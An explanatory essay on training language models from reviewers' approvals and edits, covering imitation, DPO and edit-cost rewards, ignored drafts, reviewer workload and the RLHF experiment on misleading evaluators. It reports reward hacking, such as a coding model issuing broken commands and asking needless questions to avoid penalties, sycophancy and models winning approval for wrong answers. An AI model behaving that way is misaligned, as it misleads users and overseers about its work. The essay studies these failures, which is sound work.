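# Training on reviewers' approvals: how it can entrench surface patterns, and how to test for it

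## What it means to train a model on its own review records

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time. Many organisations now use one to draft things that a person checks before they go out, such as replies to customers or a doctor's notes after an appointment. For each case, the software stores a review record containing the request, the model's output and what the reviewer did with it. These records take little extra effort to collect and come from people who know the work, which makes them attractive for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The fine-tuned model writes the next drafts, the same people review those, and their records go into the next training run.

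A reviewer can see at a glance whether an answer reads well, but checking whether it is correct may take ten minutes and require looking things up. If reviewers reward polish more reliably than correctness, each training run can make the model more polished without making it more correct, and the next run starts from that model.

### A support team and its monthly model

For example, a company might sell bookkeeping software. Its customers send in about 2,000 questions a month, the model drafts an answer to each, and six people on the support team review the drafts. In a typical month they approve 1,100, rewrite 500 and ignore 400. A reviewer can approve a draft just by sending it unchanged. A rewrite is the reviewer's edited version. When a draft is ignored, the reviewer may have disliked it, phoned the customer instead, or been away. On the first of each month, an engineer fine-tunes the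 model on the previous month's records and puts the new version into service. One cycle of drafting, review, training and release is called a round.

Companies have run loops of this kind, some much faster. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 support agents compared pairs of drafted replies while serving customers and recorded whether they would use one. This cut the time between model updates from three months to weeks. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in programming model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' reactions into a new version of the model as often as every five hours.

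### How a record changes the model

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given outputs. The engineer takes a customer's question and the answer that a reviewer approved or rewrote, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that answer a more likely continuation of the question. The adjustment covers the whole answer, fragment by fragment, so if an approved answer has a friendly opening and a wrong date, the model is trained to imitate both.

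Preference training needs two answers to the same question and a judgment of which is better. A rewrite already supplies both, because the reviewer evidently preferred the new text to the draft. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference training works on whole responses and, unlike imitation, also shows the model what to avoid.

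In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers, each answer gets a number (the reward), and training shifts the model towards answers with higher rewards. The reward can combine several criteria. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among them. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model flattered its users.

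Six reviewers can't grade the many thousands of answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning. The usual solution is a reward model, a second model that learns from past human verdicts to score new outputs in the reviewers' place. According to Lambert, engineers typically make one by fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between answers so that it returns a single number for any text.

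The same record can be used in more than one of these methods. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies logs in which users corrected a model's text. It considers training the model to imitate the corrected version, and also using edit distance as a reward, so that drafts score higher when users change less. The second option is convenient, but it can favour a wrong draft over a correct one, because fixing a wrong number of days may take only one or two characters, while a user may reword a correct but clumsy draft from top to bottom.

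### Accuracy, verdict and score

That example contains three quantities that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is whether the content is correct by a check that does not depend on the reviewer's impression, such as comparing the answer with the company's written policy and the customer's account. The verdict is whether the reviewer approved, rewrote or ignored the answer. The score is the number that training increases. In reinforcement learning it is the reward, in supervised fine-tuning the probability that the model assigns to the approved text, and in preference training the gap between the preferred answer and the other one.

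Suppose a customer bought an annual plan 40 days ago and wants the money back. The policy allows refunds for 30 days. One draft reads:

> Great question, and good news: you're fully covered! Just open Billing, choose Request refund and confirm. Your money will arrive within five working days.

Another reads:

> No. Refunds end 30 days after purchase, and you are on day 40. You can switch off renewal under Billing, and the plan will run to the end of its year.

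The first draft is wrong and the second is right, but a reviewer with sixty drafts left might well approve the first in a few seconds and rewrite the second to sound kinder. A reward model trained on a few thousand such verdicts will score the first draft higher, and reinforcement learning will then produce more drafts like it.

The verdict and the score can also differ. Suppose a more careful colleague looks up the purchase date in the first draft and corrects it. The verdict now matches the draft's accuracy, but the reward model still gives the draft a high score, and one corrected record among 2,000 will hardly change that next month. Jackson and colleagues found a different gap of this kind. Composer has to issue commands, for example to open a file, and their pipeline at first discarded every example with an invalid command. The model could therefore avoid a penalty on a task it was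 likely to fail by issuing a broken command, and training taught it to do so on purpose. This behavior came entirely from how the engineers turned reactions into numbers, not from any user's approval, and they fixed it by counting broken commands as failures.

The clearest measured case of the score and accuracy moving in opposite directions comes from medicine. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) looked at 30,000 patient encounters in which clinicians used a product that drafts their notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs didn't support, often because the clinician knew something the model had no access to. They then simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries and trained three small models to imitate the edited text. For one of them, Qwen-2.5-7B, overlap with the medical terms in clinicians'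 own summaries rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while factual accuracy against the patient's notes, rated from 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94.

This result shows that a model can come to resemble its reviewers' text more closely while more of what it writes lacks support. It comes from a single round in which another language model wrote the edits, and the cause was missing information, not reviewers approving text because it was well written.

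The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Lambert quotes its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Reviewers' approval may track accuracy quite well until someone trains a model on it. Training reinforces anything that raises approval, whether or not it makes the model more accurate.

### What drift is

A surface pattern is a feature of form that can change without changing whether the content is correct. Examples include length, bulleted lists, a confident tone, agreement with the customer, and a favourite word, such as the "goblins" that spread through ChatGPT's answers (OpenAI, *Where the goblins came from*, 2026). Most of these are easy to count. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the chat characters on its social apps. It defines an "artifact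 feature" as any function of the conversation and the reply that returns either yes or no (does the reply contain "I feel like"?) or a number (how many emojis?). It compares these features between the replies that annotators chose and those they rejected, to find patterns that may by themselves lead annotators to prefer a reply.

A surface pattern, such as a numbered list, is fine in itself. A numbered list is a good way to take someone through five menu steps. The pattern becomes a problem when reviewers approve answers that use it at the same rate whether the steps are right or wrong.

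Feedback-loop drift occurs when training rewards surface patterns, so that over several rounds approval rises or holds while accuracy stalls or falls. For example, the support team's reviewers might approve 55% of drafts in January, when an audit of 400 drafts against the written policy finds 328 correct, or 82%. By June they might approve 70%, and a team that tracked only approvals would think the model had improved, but the same kind of audit finds 296 correct, or 74%.

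The "because" in the definition matters, since approval can rise for other reasons. Cursor reported that a new version of Tab, its model for suggesting code as the user types, had a 28% higher accept rate than the old one while making 21% fewer suggestions. Users were therefore accepting about as many suggestions as before (1.28 × 0.79 ≈ 1.01) and seeing fewer unwanted ones. That's an improvement for users, but the higher rate isn't evidence that the model knows more about code. A support model that stopped drafting answers to hard questions would raise the team's approval rate in the same way.

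### Two things that look like drift

A model overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. The team can catch this by holding back some of last month's records and checking whether the model does as well on those as on the records it trained on. This check doesn't detect drift, because the problem with the June model is that it wins approval even on questions it wasn't trained on.

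Lambert makes the same distinction between overfitting and overoptimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training cases but worse on new ones by the same measure. Overoptimisation is training so hard on an imperfect score that the score rises, on new cases as well as training cases, while real quality falls. It can happen in a single training run, whereas drift needs several rounds. Drift may not need especially hard training in any of them, because each month's model writes the drafts from which the next month's records come.

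A single failure can involve both overfitting and overoptimisation, as the twelfth version of Meta's model did. Meta's reward model for public traffic preferred this version's replies to the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, while successful versions had scored between 50% and 65%. On internal traffic the figure was 43.7%. When Meta released the version to a random group of users, engagement depth, which measures how much people use the product once they use it at all, fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues call this overfitting of the reward model, and the gap between the two kinds of traffic supports that explanation. But the score had also stopped reflecting what it was meant to measure, which is overoptimisation. Nie's team now treats any win rate above 65% as a warning.

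The other change that can be mistaken for drift is a change in the incoming questions. Suppose the model answers 90% of easy questions correctly and 60% of hard ones. When 80% of questions are easy, its accuracy is 84%. If the company launches a complicated new product and half the questions become hard, accuracy drops to 75% even though the model hasn't changed. Testing every version on the same fixed set of old questions prevents this confusion, because drift can then still change the result but a new mix of customers can't.

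Even the fixed set needs upkeep, because the right answers change. If the company extends its refund period to 45 days, the plain draft above becomes wrong without any retraining. Zhao and colleagues built their system largely to keep up with such changes in policies, product features and users' preferences, which they call "drift". Regular retraining corrects that kind of drift but causes the kind discussed here, and a team may well have both at once.

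### Where the evidence comes from

No published study follows the whole loop inside one organisation and records accuracy, verdicts and scores each round. The evidence comes from chat assistants, coding tools and laboratory simulations, and each piece covers one or two steps of the loop.

The Airbnb pilot is the closest match to the support team. It drew on more than 5,000 customer cases, and retraining on the agents' records raised a helpfulness score from 0.658 to 0.713 and the correctness of responses from 0.851 to 0.882. These gains are encouraging, and they are evidence against assuming that every such loop makes a model worse. However, this is a single before-and-after comparison, and the correctness figure is based on the agents' own reviews, so it can't reveal errors that agents tend to miss.

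In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained only on the replies that agents had clearly preferred. Helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation correctness, the overlap between the sources the model cited and those a person cited, fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they trained only on preferred replies that agents had also adopted, both measures rose from the same starting points, helpfulness to 0.718 and citation correctness to 0.137.

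Meta's account comes closest to describing a complete loop. It covers 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of which were released to the public. Seven of those eight raised engagement, which was the goal, but role-playing characters aren't expected to give authoritative answers about things like refunds. Nie and colleagues do report standard tests of knowledge and reasoning for the versions before launch. Most results held steady or improved from the second version to the seventh, although the seventh scored 50.5% on a benchmark of competition mathematics, against 68.0% for the general-purpose model it started from. They report no such tests for the eight public versions, which learned from millions of real users.

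Cursor's loop is the fastest. Jackson and colleagues report that with it, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. Code that stays in place has probably passed some kind of test, so keeping an edit is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, but it still reflects the user's judgment.

Simulations can supply the missing measurement because the researcher decides in advance what counts as correct, but they replace the human reviewers. Jeong and colleagues had working clinicians' real edits to study, but those edits belong to a company and are not public, so the edits in their training experiments came from a language model.

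## How approvals, rewrites and ignored outputs become training signals

Before the support team can train on a month's 1,100 approvals, 500 rewrites and 400 ignored drafts, an engineer has to decide which texts the model should imitate, which it should avoid, and what score to give the ignored drafts. Depending on these choices, the same records can produce quite different models.

### Approvals

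In the notation of *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, x is the customer's question, y is the model's draft, and y′ is the text the reviewer sends. If the reviewer changes nothing, then y′ = y, which the paper calls an "empty edit". Approvals and rewrites therefore have the same format, and three training methods can use them. Below, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer y given x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the old model that wrote the drafts.

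Imitation (supervised fine-tuning) raises this quantity, averaged over all records:

log π(y′ | x)

Preference training raises the following one, in the common version called direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

log σ( β × [ log (π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)) − log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) ] )

The bracket compares how much probability the final text has gained since training began with how much the draft has gained. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts.

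The remaining method turns each record into a cost, c = Δ(y, y′). This is the edit distance, the number of words (or word fragments) someone must insert, delete or replace to get from the draft to the final text. The engineer trains a second model, f, to predict the cost of any draft, and then uses reinforcement learning to lower

f(x, y) + β × log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

averaged over the answers that the new model writes. The added term is a penalty for moving too far from the old model.

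An approval has a different effect in each method. With imitation, the model trains on its own draft. Training on everything it wrote would change nothing on average, so what it learns depends on which drafts the reviewers approve. If they approve friendly drafts more often than blunt ones, training on the 1,100 approvals makes the model friendlier. With DPO, the two terms in the bracket are identical, so the record contributes log σ(0) = log ½ whatever the model does. The approvals therefore have no effect, and the model learns only from the 500 rewrites. With edit distance, an approved draft scores 0, the best score possible.

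When a hurried reviewer approves a wrong draft, imitation trains the model to repeat it, and the draft gets an edit cost of zero, the best possible score. DPO skips the draft, which makes DPO the safest of the three methods in this case. But DPO also skips every correct draft that a reviewer approved, so it doesn't reinforce plain, accurate answers that needed no changes.

The approval itself can also be unreliable. In the Airbnb pilot, human experts and a language model compared the support agents' labels with what the agents actually sent to customers. Zhao and colleagues describe agents who preferred one draft but sent the other, and agents who rejected a draft for its formatting and then used the same formatting themselves. The checkers agreed with 77.5% of the labels on whether an agent had adopted a draft. Zhao and colleagues also tried using a language model to filter out doubtful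 records, which removed 34.5% of the examples for the model that writes replies. The correctness of its replies stayed at 0.880 and its citations matched people's slightly better (0.131 against 0.112), so the removed records had apparently been contributing very little.

### A corrected tone and a wrong figure

A rewrite tells the engineer more than an approval, because it shows what the reviewer wanted instead. However, it contains only the changes that the reviewer thought to make. Suppose the bookkeeping company deletes closed accounts after 30 days, and a customer who is leaving asks about old invoices. The model drafts:

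> We delete closed accounts after 60 days. Export your invoices before then.

The reviewer finds this cold, warms it up and doesn't check the number:

> Sorry to see you go! We delete closed accounts after 60 days, so please export your invoices before then.

Imitation trains the model on all 19 words of the rewrite, including "60". Suppose the model gives "60" a probability of 0.7 at this point in the sentence and the correct "30" a probability of 0.2. A training step raises the model's internal score for "60" in proportion to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and lowers its score for "30" in proportion to 0.2. The reviewer only meant to fix the tone, but the model is now more likely to give the wrong figure.

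The wrong figure, "60", appears in both the draft and the rewrite. DPO raises its probability in the rewrite and lowers it in the draft. The two sentences are almost the same, so these effects mostly cancel, though not exactly, because the words before the figure differ. The model mainly learns to apologise and say "please", and it remains about as likely to give the wrong figure.

The reviewer inserted seven words into a twelve-word draft, all to make it warmer, so the edit distance is 7/12, or 0.58. An equally cold draft with the correct figure would have had the same edit distance, so training the cost model on edit distance doesn't teach it to favor "30". Reinforcement learning then makes the drafts warmer but leaves the figure roughly unchanged.

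A more careful reviewer would have fixed the number too. Imitation would then train on "30", and DPO would favor "30" over "60", as the company wants. The edit cost would rise from 7/12 to 8/12. That's an improvement, but the cold tone would still count seven times as much as an error that could lose a customer's invoices.

### How the methods compare in theory and in tests

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* also proves how close each method can get to the best possible model. "Best" here means the model whose drafts users edit least, with the same penalty for straying from the old one:

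π*(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(−c(x, y) / β)

where c(x, y) is the expected edit cost. Accuracy appears nowhere in this formula. If every reviewer overlooks the deletion period, a model that kindly tells everyone "60 days" can be optimal.

The proofs for imitation and DPO assume that users tend to edit towards this optimum, and that from any draft they reach the ideal answer with a probability of at least γ. One round of imitation can then leave up to 1 − γ of the original gap, however many records there are. If reviewers reach the ideal answer for one draft in five, up to 80% of the gap can remain. Each further round shrinks this limit by the same factor, so at most 0.8⁵, or 33%, remains after five rounds (ignoring sampling error). This is a serious argument in favour of such loops, since under these assumptions they converge, though on whatever reviewers stop editing.

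DPO leaves no such gap because it uses only the direction of each edit, but its records must cover the kinds of answers the new model might give. Learning from edit cost doesn't require the assumption about how users edit. It looks best when edit cost is simple to predict and the old model already gives good answers reasonably often.

In the experiments, a language model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user and edited summaries and emails to fit hidden preferences such as "second person narrative". When editing the training examples, it applied every preference in some runs and only a few at a time in others. In the test, it always applied all of them. The table gives the average edit distance in the test, divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

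| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models by live edit cost | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation did well on summaries when the edits were thorough and barely helped when they were partial, as the theory predicts. DPO did much better on emails than on summaries. In one case, its summaries needed more editing than the untrained model's. DPO-trained models also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetition before scoring. Combining the two methods gave by far the best summaries.

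These results are about style, as the simulated users had no facts to check. The researchers also didn't test reinforcement learning on edit cost, because it was hard to implement. The experiments are decent evidence that rewrites can teach a model its reviewers' preferences, but they can't show what happens to wrong figures when a model learns from rewrites.

### When the reviewer knows more than the model

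A rewrite can also be a misleading training signal when it adds correct information that the model didn't have. Suppose an agent phones the customer, learns that she has two accounts, and adds "this applies to both of your accounts" to the draft. Nothing in the model's input supports that sentence, so training the model to imitate the rewrite teaches it to make up details of this kind.

This lowered factual accuracy in the simulated hospital summaries. Jeong and colleagues partly fixed the problem by splitting each rewrite into single changes, having a language model label each one, and undoing the changes that the patient's notes didn't support before training on the result. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten hospital admissions. In eight of the ten, they found the untrained model's summaries better supported than those from the model trained on the raw rewrites. The model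 trained on the filtered rewrites produced summaries that were as well supported as the untrained model's, or better, in nine. The sample was small, but the automatic scores showed the same pattern.

The filtered rewrites also made Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries twice as long (220 words on average instead of 109) with little or no loss of support, so growing length doesn't always mean something has gone wrong.

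Jeong's team also labelled whether each change was a general improvement or one clinician's personal preference, with much worse results. The labels matched the experts' majority view in 13 of 25 cases, and the experts were unanimous in only 16. Stripping surface patterns out of rewrites requires much the same judgment, so it is likely to be difficult too.

The other option is to ask the reviewer. Airbnb's agents could flag information that they had relied on but the model had lacked. Checkers agreed with 76.5% of the flags agents made during the conversation, but only 63.9% of those they made afterwards. Timing made almost no difference to agreement on the agents' other labels. People seem to forget what they had to look up sooner than they forget which draft they liked.

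### Ignored outputs

The record of an ignored draft doesn't show why the reviewer didn't send it. The draft may have been wrong, the customer may have already solved the problem, or the reviewer may never have opened the draft. It may also have been good enough that the reviewer phoned the customer and told them what it said.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the problem with a short equation:

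Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, T is 1 if the user is inclined to react at all, and Y is 1 if the log shows a positive reaction, such as copying the text. Y can be 1 only if Y* and T are both 1. If the log shows no positive reaction, the user may have disliked the answer, not been inclined to react, or both.

For example, suppose that 70 of every 100 drafts are good, whatever the subject, and that reviewers ignore every bad draft and either send or ignore each good one, with no rewrites. For questions about menus, they send 90% of the good drafts, so they send 63 and ignore 37, of which 7 (19%) were good. For billing disputes, they prefer to phone and send only 20% of the good drafts, so they send 14 and ignore 86, of which 56 (65%) were good. An engineer who counts ignored drafts as rejected would train the model to treat its dispute answers as much worse than its menu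 answers, though they are equally good.

Wang's team used three public datasets of rated answers to measure how much treating silence as rejection hurts reward models. They hid ratings to simulate users who didn't react, trained reward models on the remaining data, and checked how well these predicted the real ratings. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Treating silence as rejection gave 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55 on the three datasets, compared with 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79 for the team's own method. That method trains two predictors together, one for whether the user likes an answer and one for whether the user would react, and divides each silent case among the possible explanations according to their probabilities.

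The method depends on accurate estimates of those probabilities, which the log alone can't provide. A 14% approval rate equally fits both good drafts that reviewers rarely use (0.7 × 0.2) and bad drafts that they usually use when they can (0.2 × 0.7). Telling these apart requires modelling assumptions or outside information, such as a random audit of ignored drafts. Wang and colleagues also assume that every positive reaction reflects a real preference, so their simulation includes no misclicks or hasty approvals.

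Some systems treat an ignored suggestion as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's training method with an open-source code editor. If the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, or edits something else, the software logs the suggestion as rejected, even if the user is still reading it and it is a good suggestion. The reported improvement, from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, came from experiments in which a language model judged the suggestions in place of users, so they didn't test the ten-second rule.

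### Cursor's price for a rejected suggestion

Code completion has one advantage over customer support, which is that the model can choose to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trains its Tab model to make that choice in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, which Cursor published in September 2025. In their simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

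0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero exactly when p is above 25%. A model that maximises the reward will therefore show a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is more than one in four, and otherwise stay silent. The company can put the threshold wherever it likes. For 40%, it would pay 0.6 for an acceptance and −0.4 for a rejection. (Cursor's real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.)

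The formula includes the chance that users accept a suggestion, but not whether the suggestion is correct. A wrong suggestion that 60% of users would accept gets an average reward of 0.35. A correct one that only 20% would accept gets −0.05, so training teaches the model to withhold it.

Nearly all of the improvement in the new version of Tab came from showing fewer suggestions that users didn't accept. If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one, with 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher accept rate, would show 790, and users would accept 38.4% of them, or 303. The number they didn't accept would drop from 700 to 487. This assumes that the 28% is a relative increase and that both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions. If Cursor meant 28 percentage points, users would have accepted 458, but "28% higher" normally means a relative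 increase.

Rewarding acceptance can do harm even when the reward only affects which suggestions are shown. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used data from 535 programmers to predict which suggestions they would accept. Withholding the others avoided a significant share of rejections, a useful reduction in interruptions. But the researchers also showed that using acceptance as the reward for these decisions can lead to worse suggestions, which they call "an unexpected pitfall".

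### Using what the user wrote instead

Another approach is to train on the finished work instead of the user's reaction. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a code completion tool at Tencent Cloud. When the model makes a suggestion, the software records the code just before and just after the cursor. Once the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the software takes whatever is now between those two pieces, and another language model cuts it to the length of a single suggestion. The completion model then learns to imitate that text, whether the user accepted the suggestion, changed it or typed something else. The support team could do something similar by matching each ignored draft with the message the agent eventually sent.

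Sometimes the gap stays empty, which means the right output was no suggestion. Dong's team found that with 50,000 examples, one empty case for every ten others worked best. Too many empty cases made the model less likely to suggest anything. Dong's team controls this tendency through the mix of examples, whereas Tab's engineers control it through the reward.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. As with Tab, the change looks bigger when measured by the accept rate than by the model's contribution to the work.

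The method depends on whether the finished code is good instead of whether the user liked a suggestion. Dong and colleagues generally treat the finished code as correct because programmers are responsible for making their code work, but they acknowledge that it may be a "compromise", such as a quick workaround. The assumption is even weaker in customer support, because a message with the wrong deletion period can be sent as easily as one with the right period.

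### Records that never reach training

Some records drop out before anyone turns them into a signal, as Composer's broken commands did. These records in effect earn zero, as Tab does when it makes no suggestion, although Cursor set Tab's zero deliberately and Composer's arose by accident. Suppose a solved task earns 1 and a failed task −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is worse than the zero for a discarded example. Training makes the failed attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all the model's possible actions must add up to 1, the actions that training never penalises become more likely.

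In the same March 2026 post, Jackson and colleagues described another way the model could avoid a penalty. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits to the user's code. Asking a question didn't count as an edit, so the model could put off a risky change by asking the user to clarify the request, and avoid any penalty for bad code. Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking more questions kept increasing its reward. Without a correction, the model would have made fewer and fewer edits. The engineers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

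If the support team used reinforcement learning and discarded its 400 ignored drafts, the model could avoid penalties in a similar way. Reviewers might rarely approve a reply like "Could you tell me a little more about your account?", but if they mostly ignored it rather than rewriting it, it would rarely be penalized either.

Despite these problems, Composer improved. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the new version responded 10.3% faster, on top of the small gains in lasting edits and satisfied users. Single reactions are noisy, so each update uses billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, and Cursor runs its own coding tests before every release.

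Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes such failures more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done and won't tolerate cheating, so "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report". This is convincing for failures that users can see, such as a command that doesn't run or a pointless question, although it was Cursor's own monitoring that caught the clarifying questions. The argument is much weaker for the friendly message with the wrong deletion period. The customer has no reason to complain until she comes back on day 45 for invoices that the company has already deleted, and by then the approved message has been used in a training run.

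## What reviewers and automated judges approve by mistake

A reviewer who sends the friendly message with the wrong deletion period has approved an incorrect draft. The false approval rate is the share of incorrect drafts that reviewers approve. Review records alone aren't enough to calculate it, because they don't show which drafts were wrong. Someone has to check a sample of drafts independently or add drafts with known errors to the review queue.

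In January, the audit found 82% of the support team's drafts correct, so about 1,640 of the month's 2,000 drafts were right and 360 were wrong. If the 1,100 approvals included 180 of the wrong drafts, the false approval rate would be 180/360, or 50%. The other 920 approvals would cover 56% of the correct drafts. About 84% of approved drafts would then be correct, hardly better than the 82% among all drafts.

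Now suppose half the drafts are friendly and half are blunt, and reviewers approve 70% of the friendly ones and 40% of the blunt ones. That also comes to 1,100 approvals. Approval therefore predicts a draft's tone much better than its correctness.

### Why errors get past reviewers

At ten minutes per check, a reviewer with sixty drafts left would need ten hours to check them all. If 18% of drafts are wrong, finding one error takes an average of about 56 minutes (10 ÷ 0.18), even if checking never misses an error. If the model improves until only 5% are wrong, the average rises to 200 minutes, so reviewers have less reason to check a model's drafts as it gets better.

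People can catch most errors when they take the time. *For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a result in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. For example, a reply that explains how to close an account can read well even if it doesn't mention that closing the account deletes the invoices.

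A reviewer reading a finished draft only has to decide whether anything looks wrong, whereas someone writing from scratch has to look up the refund period. The draft can also pull the reviewer's judgment toward what it already says, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people whose text editor showed them AI suggestions as they wrote. One participant described the suggestions as "more like a default", and several seemed willing to keep text that they only loosely agreed with. Participants also praised how well the sentences were built, regardless of what they argued. These were interviews about opinion writing, so they can't be used to estimate a false approval rate, but a reviewer who accepts text on loose agreement could miss a wrong refund period.

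Reviewers don't always approve drafts easily, though. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Raters often scored the drafts as high as clinicians' own replies, or higher. But in live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. Most of the studies used simulated or anonymised messages, so the ratings and the pilot results come from different settings. Still, a clinician who is responsible for a message may well be stricter than someone asked to rate it.

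### Workload and working conditions

When a model produces more drafts, reviewers have less time for each one. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code) from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

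The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. Approvals without comment therefore rose from about 56% to about 70% of the pull requests that people reviewed. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load almost entirely by approving more pull requests without comment.

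A silent approval isn't necessarily a mistake. The study shows that reviewers gave each change less visible attention, but it didn't measure how many errors got through as a result. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects and is diluted by the growing volume of changes. They also found that changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones, so reviewers weren't simply trusting the AI.

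Tiredness and stress could do more than make verdicts noisy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain can push many reviewers' verdicts in the same direction. They write the chance that a reviewer prefers answer y to answer y′ as

p(y preferred to y′) = average over s of σ( r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s) )

where s is the reviewer's state at the time, and r(x, y | s) is how good the answer seems to someone in that state. A reward model learns from this average.

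For example, rested reviewers might choose a plain, correct draft over a polished, wrong one 70% of the time, while strained reviewers choose it only 40% of the time. If half the comparisons come from strained reviewers, the correct draft wins 55% of them. If a product launch raises the strained reviewers' share to 80%, the correct draft wins only 46%. Collecting more verdicts under those conditions would then make the reward model more likely to score the wrong draft higher.

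Checking whether reviewers agree may not reveal this either, because people under the same pressure can make the same mistake. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence on reviewers' psychological strain comes from content moderation, where people look at disturbing material all day, rather than from work comparing ordinary answers.

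### The best-known experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured false approvals before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The experiment had two tasks. In the first, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve an assigned problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge the program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts, such as $3 instead of $1.50 on a reading question.

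For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot had mostly written two or three simple tests. The imitation was quite close. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

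After training, evaluators approved more outputs in all three set-ups, although the outputs were barely more correct, if at all:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False approval rate before | False approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

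Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change doesn't come from a different mix of questions. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

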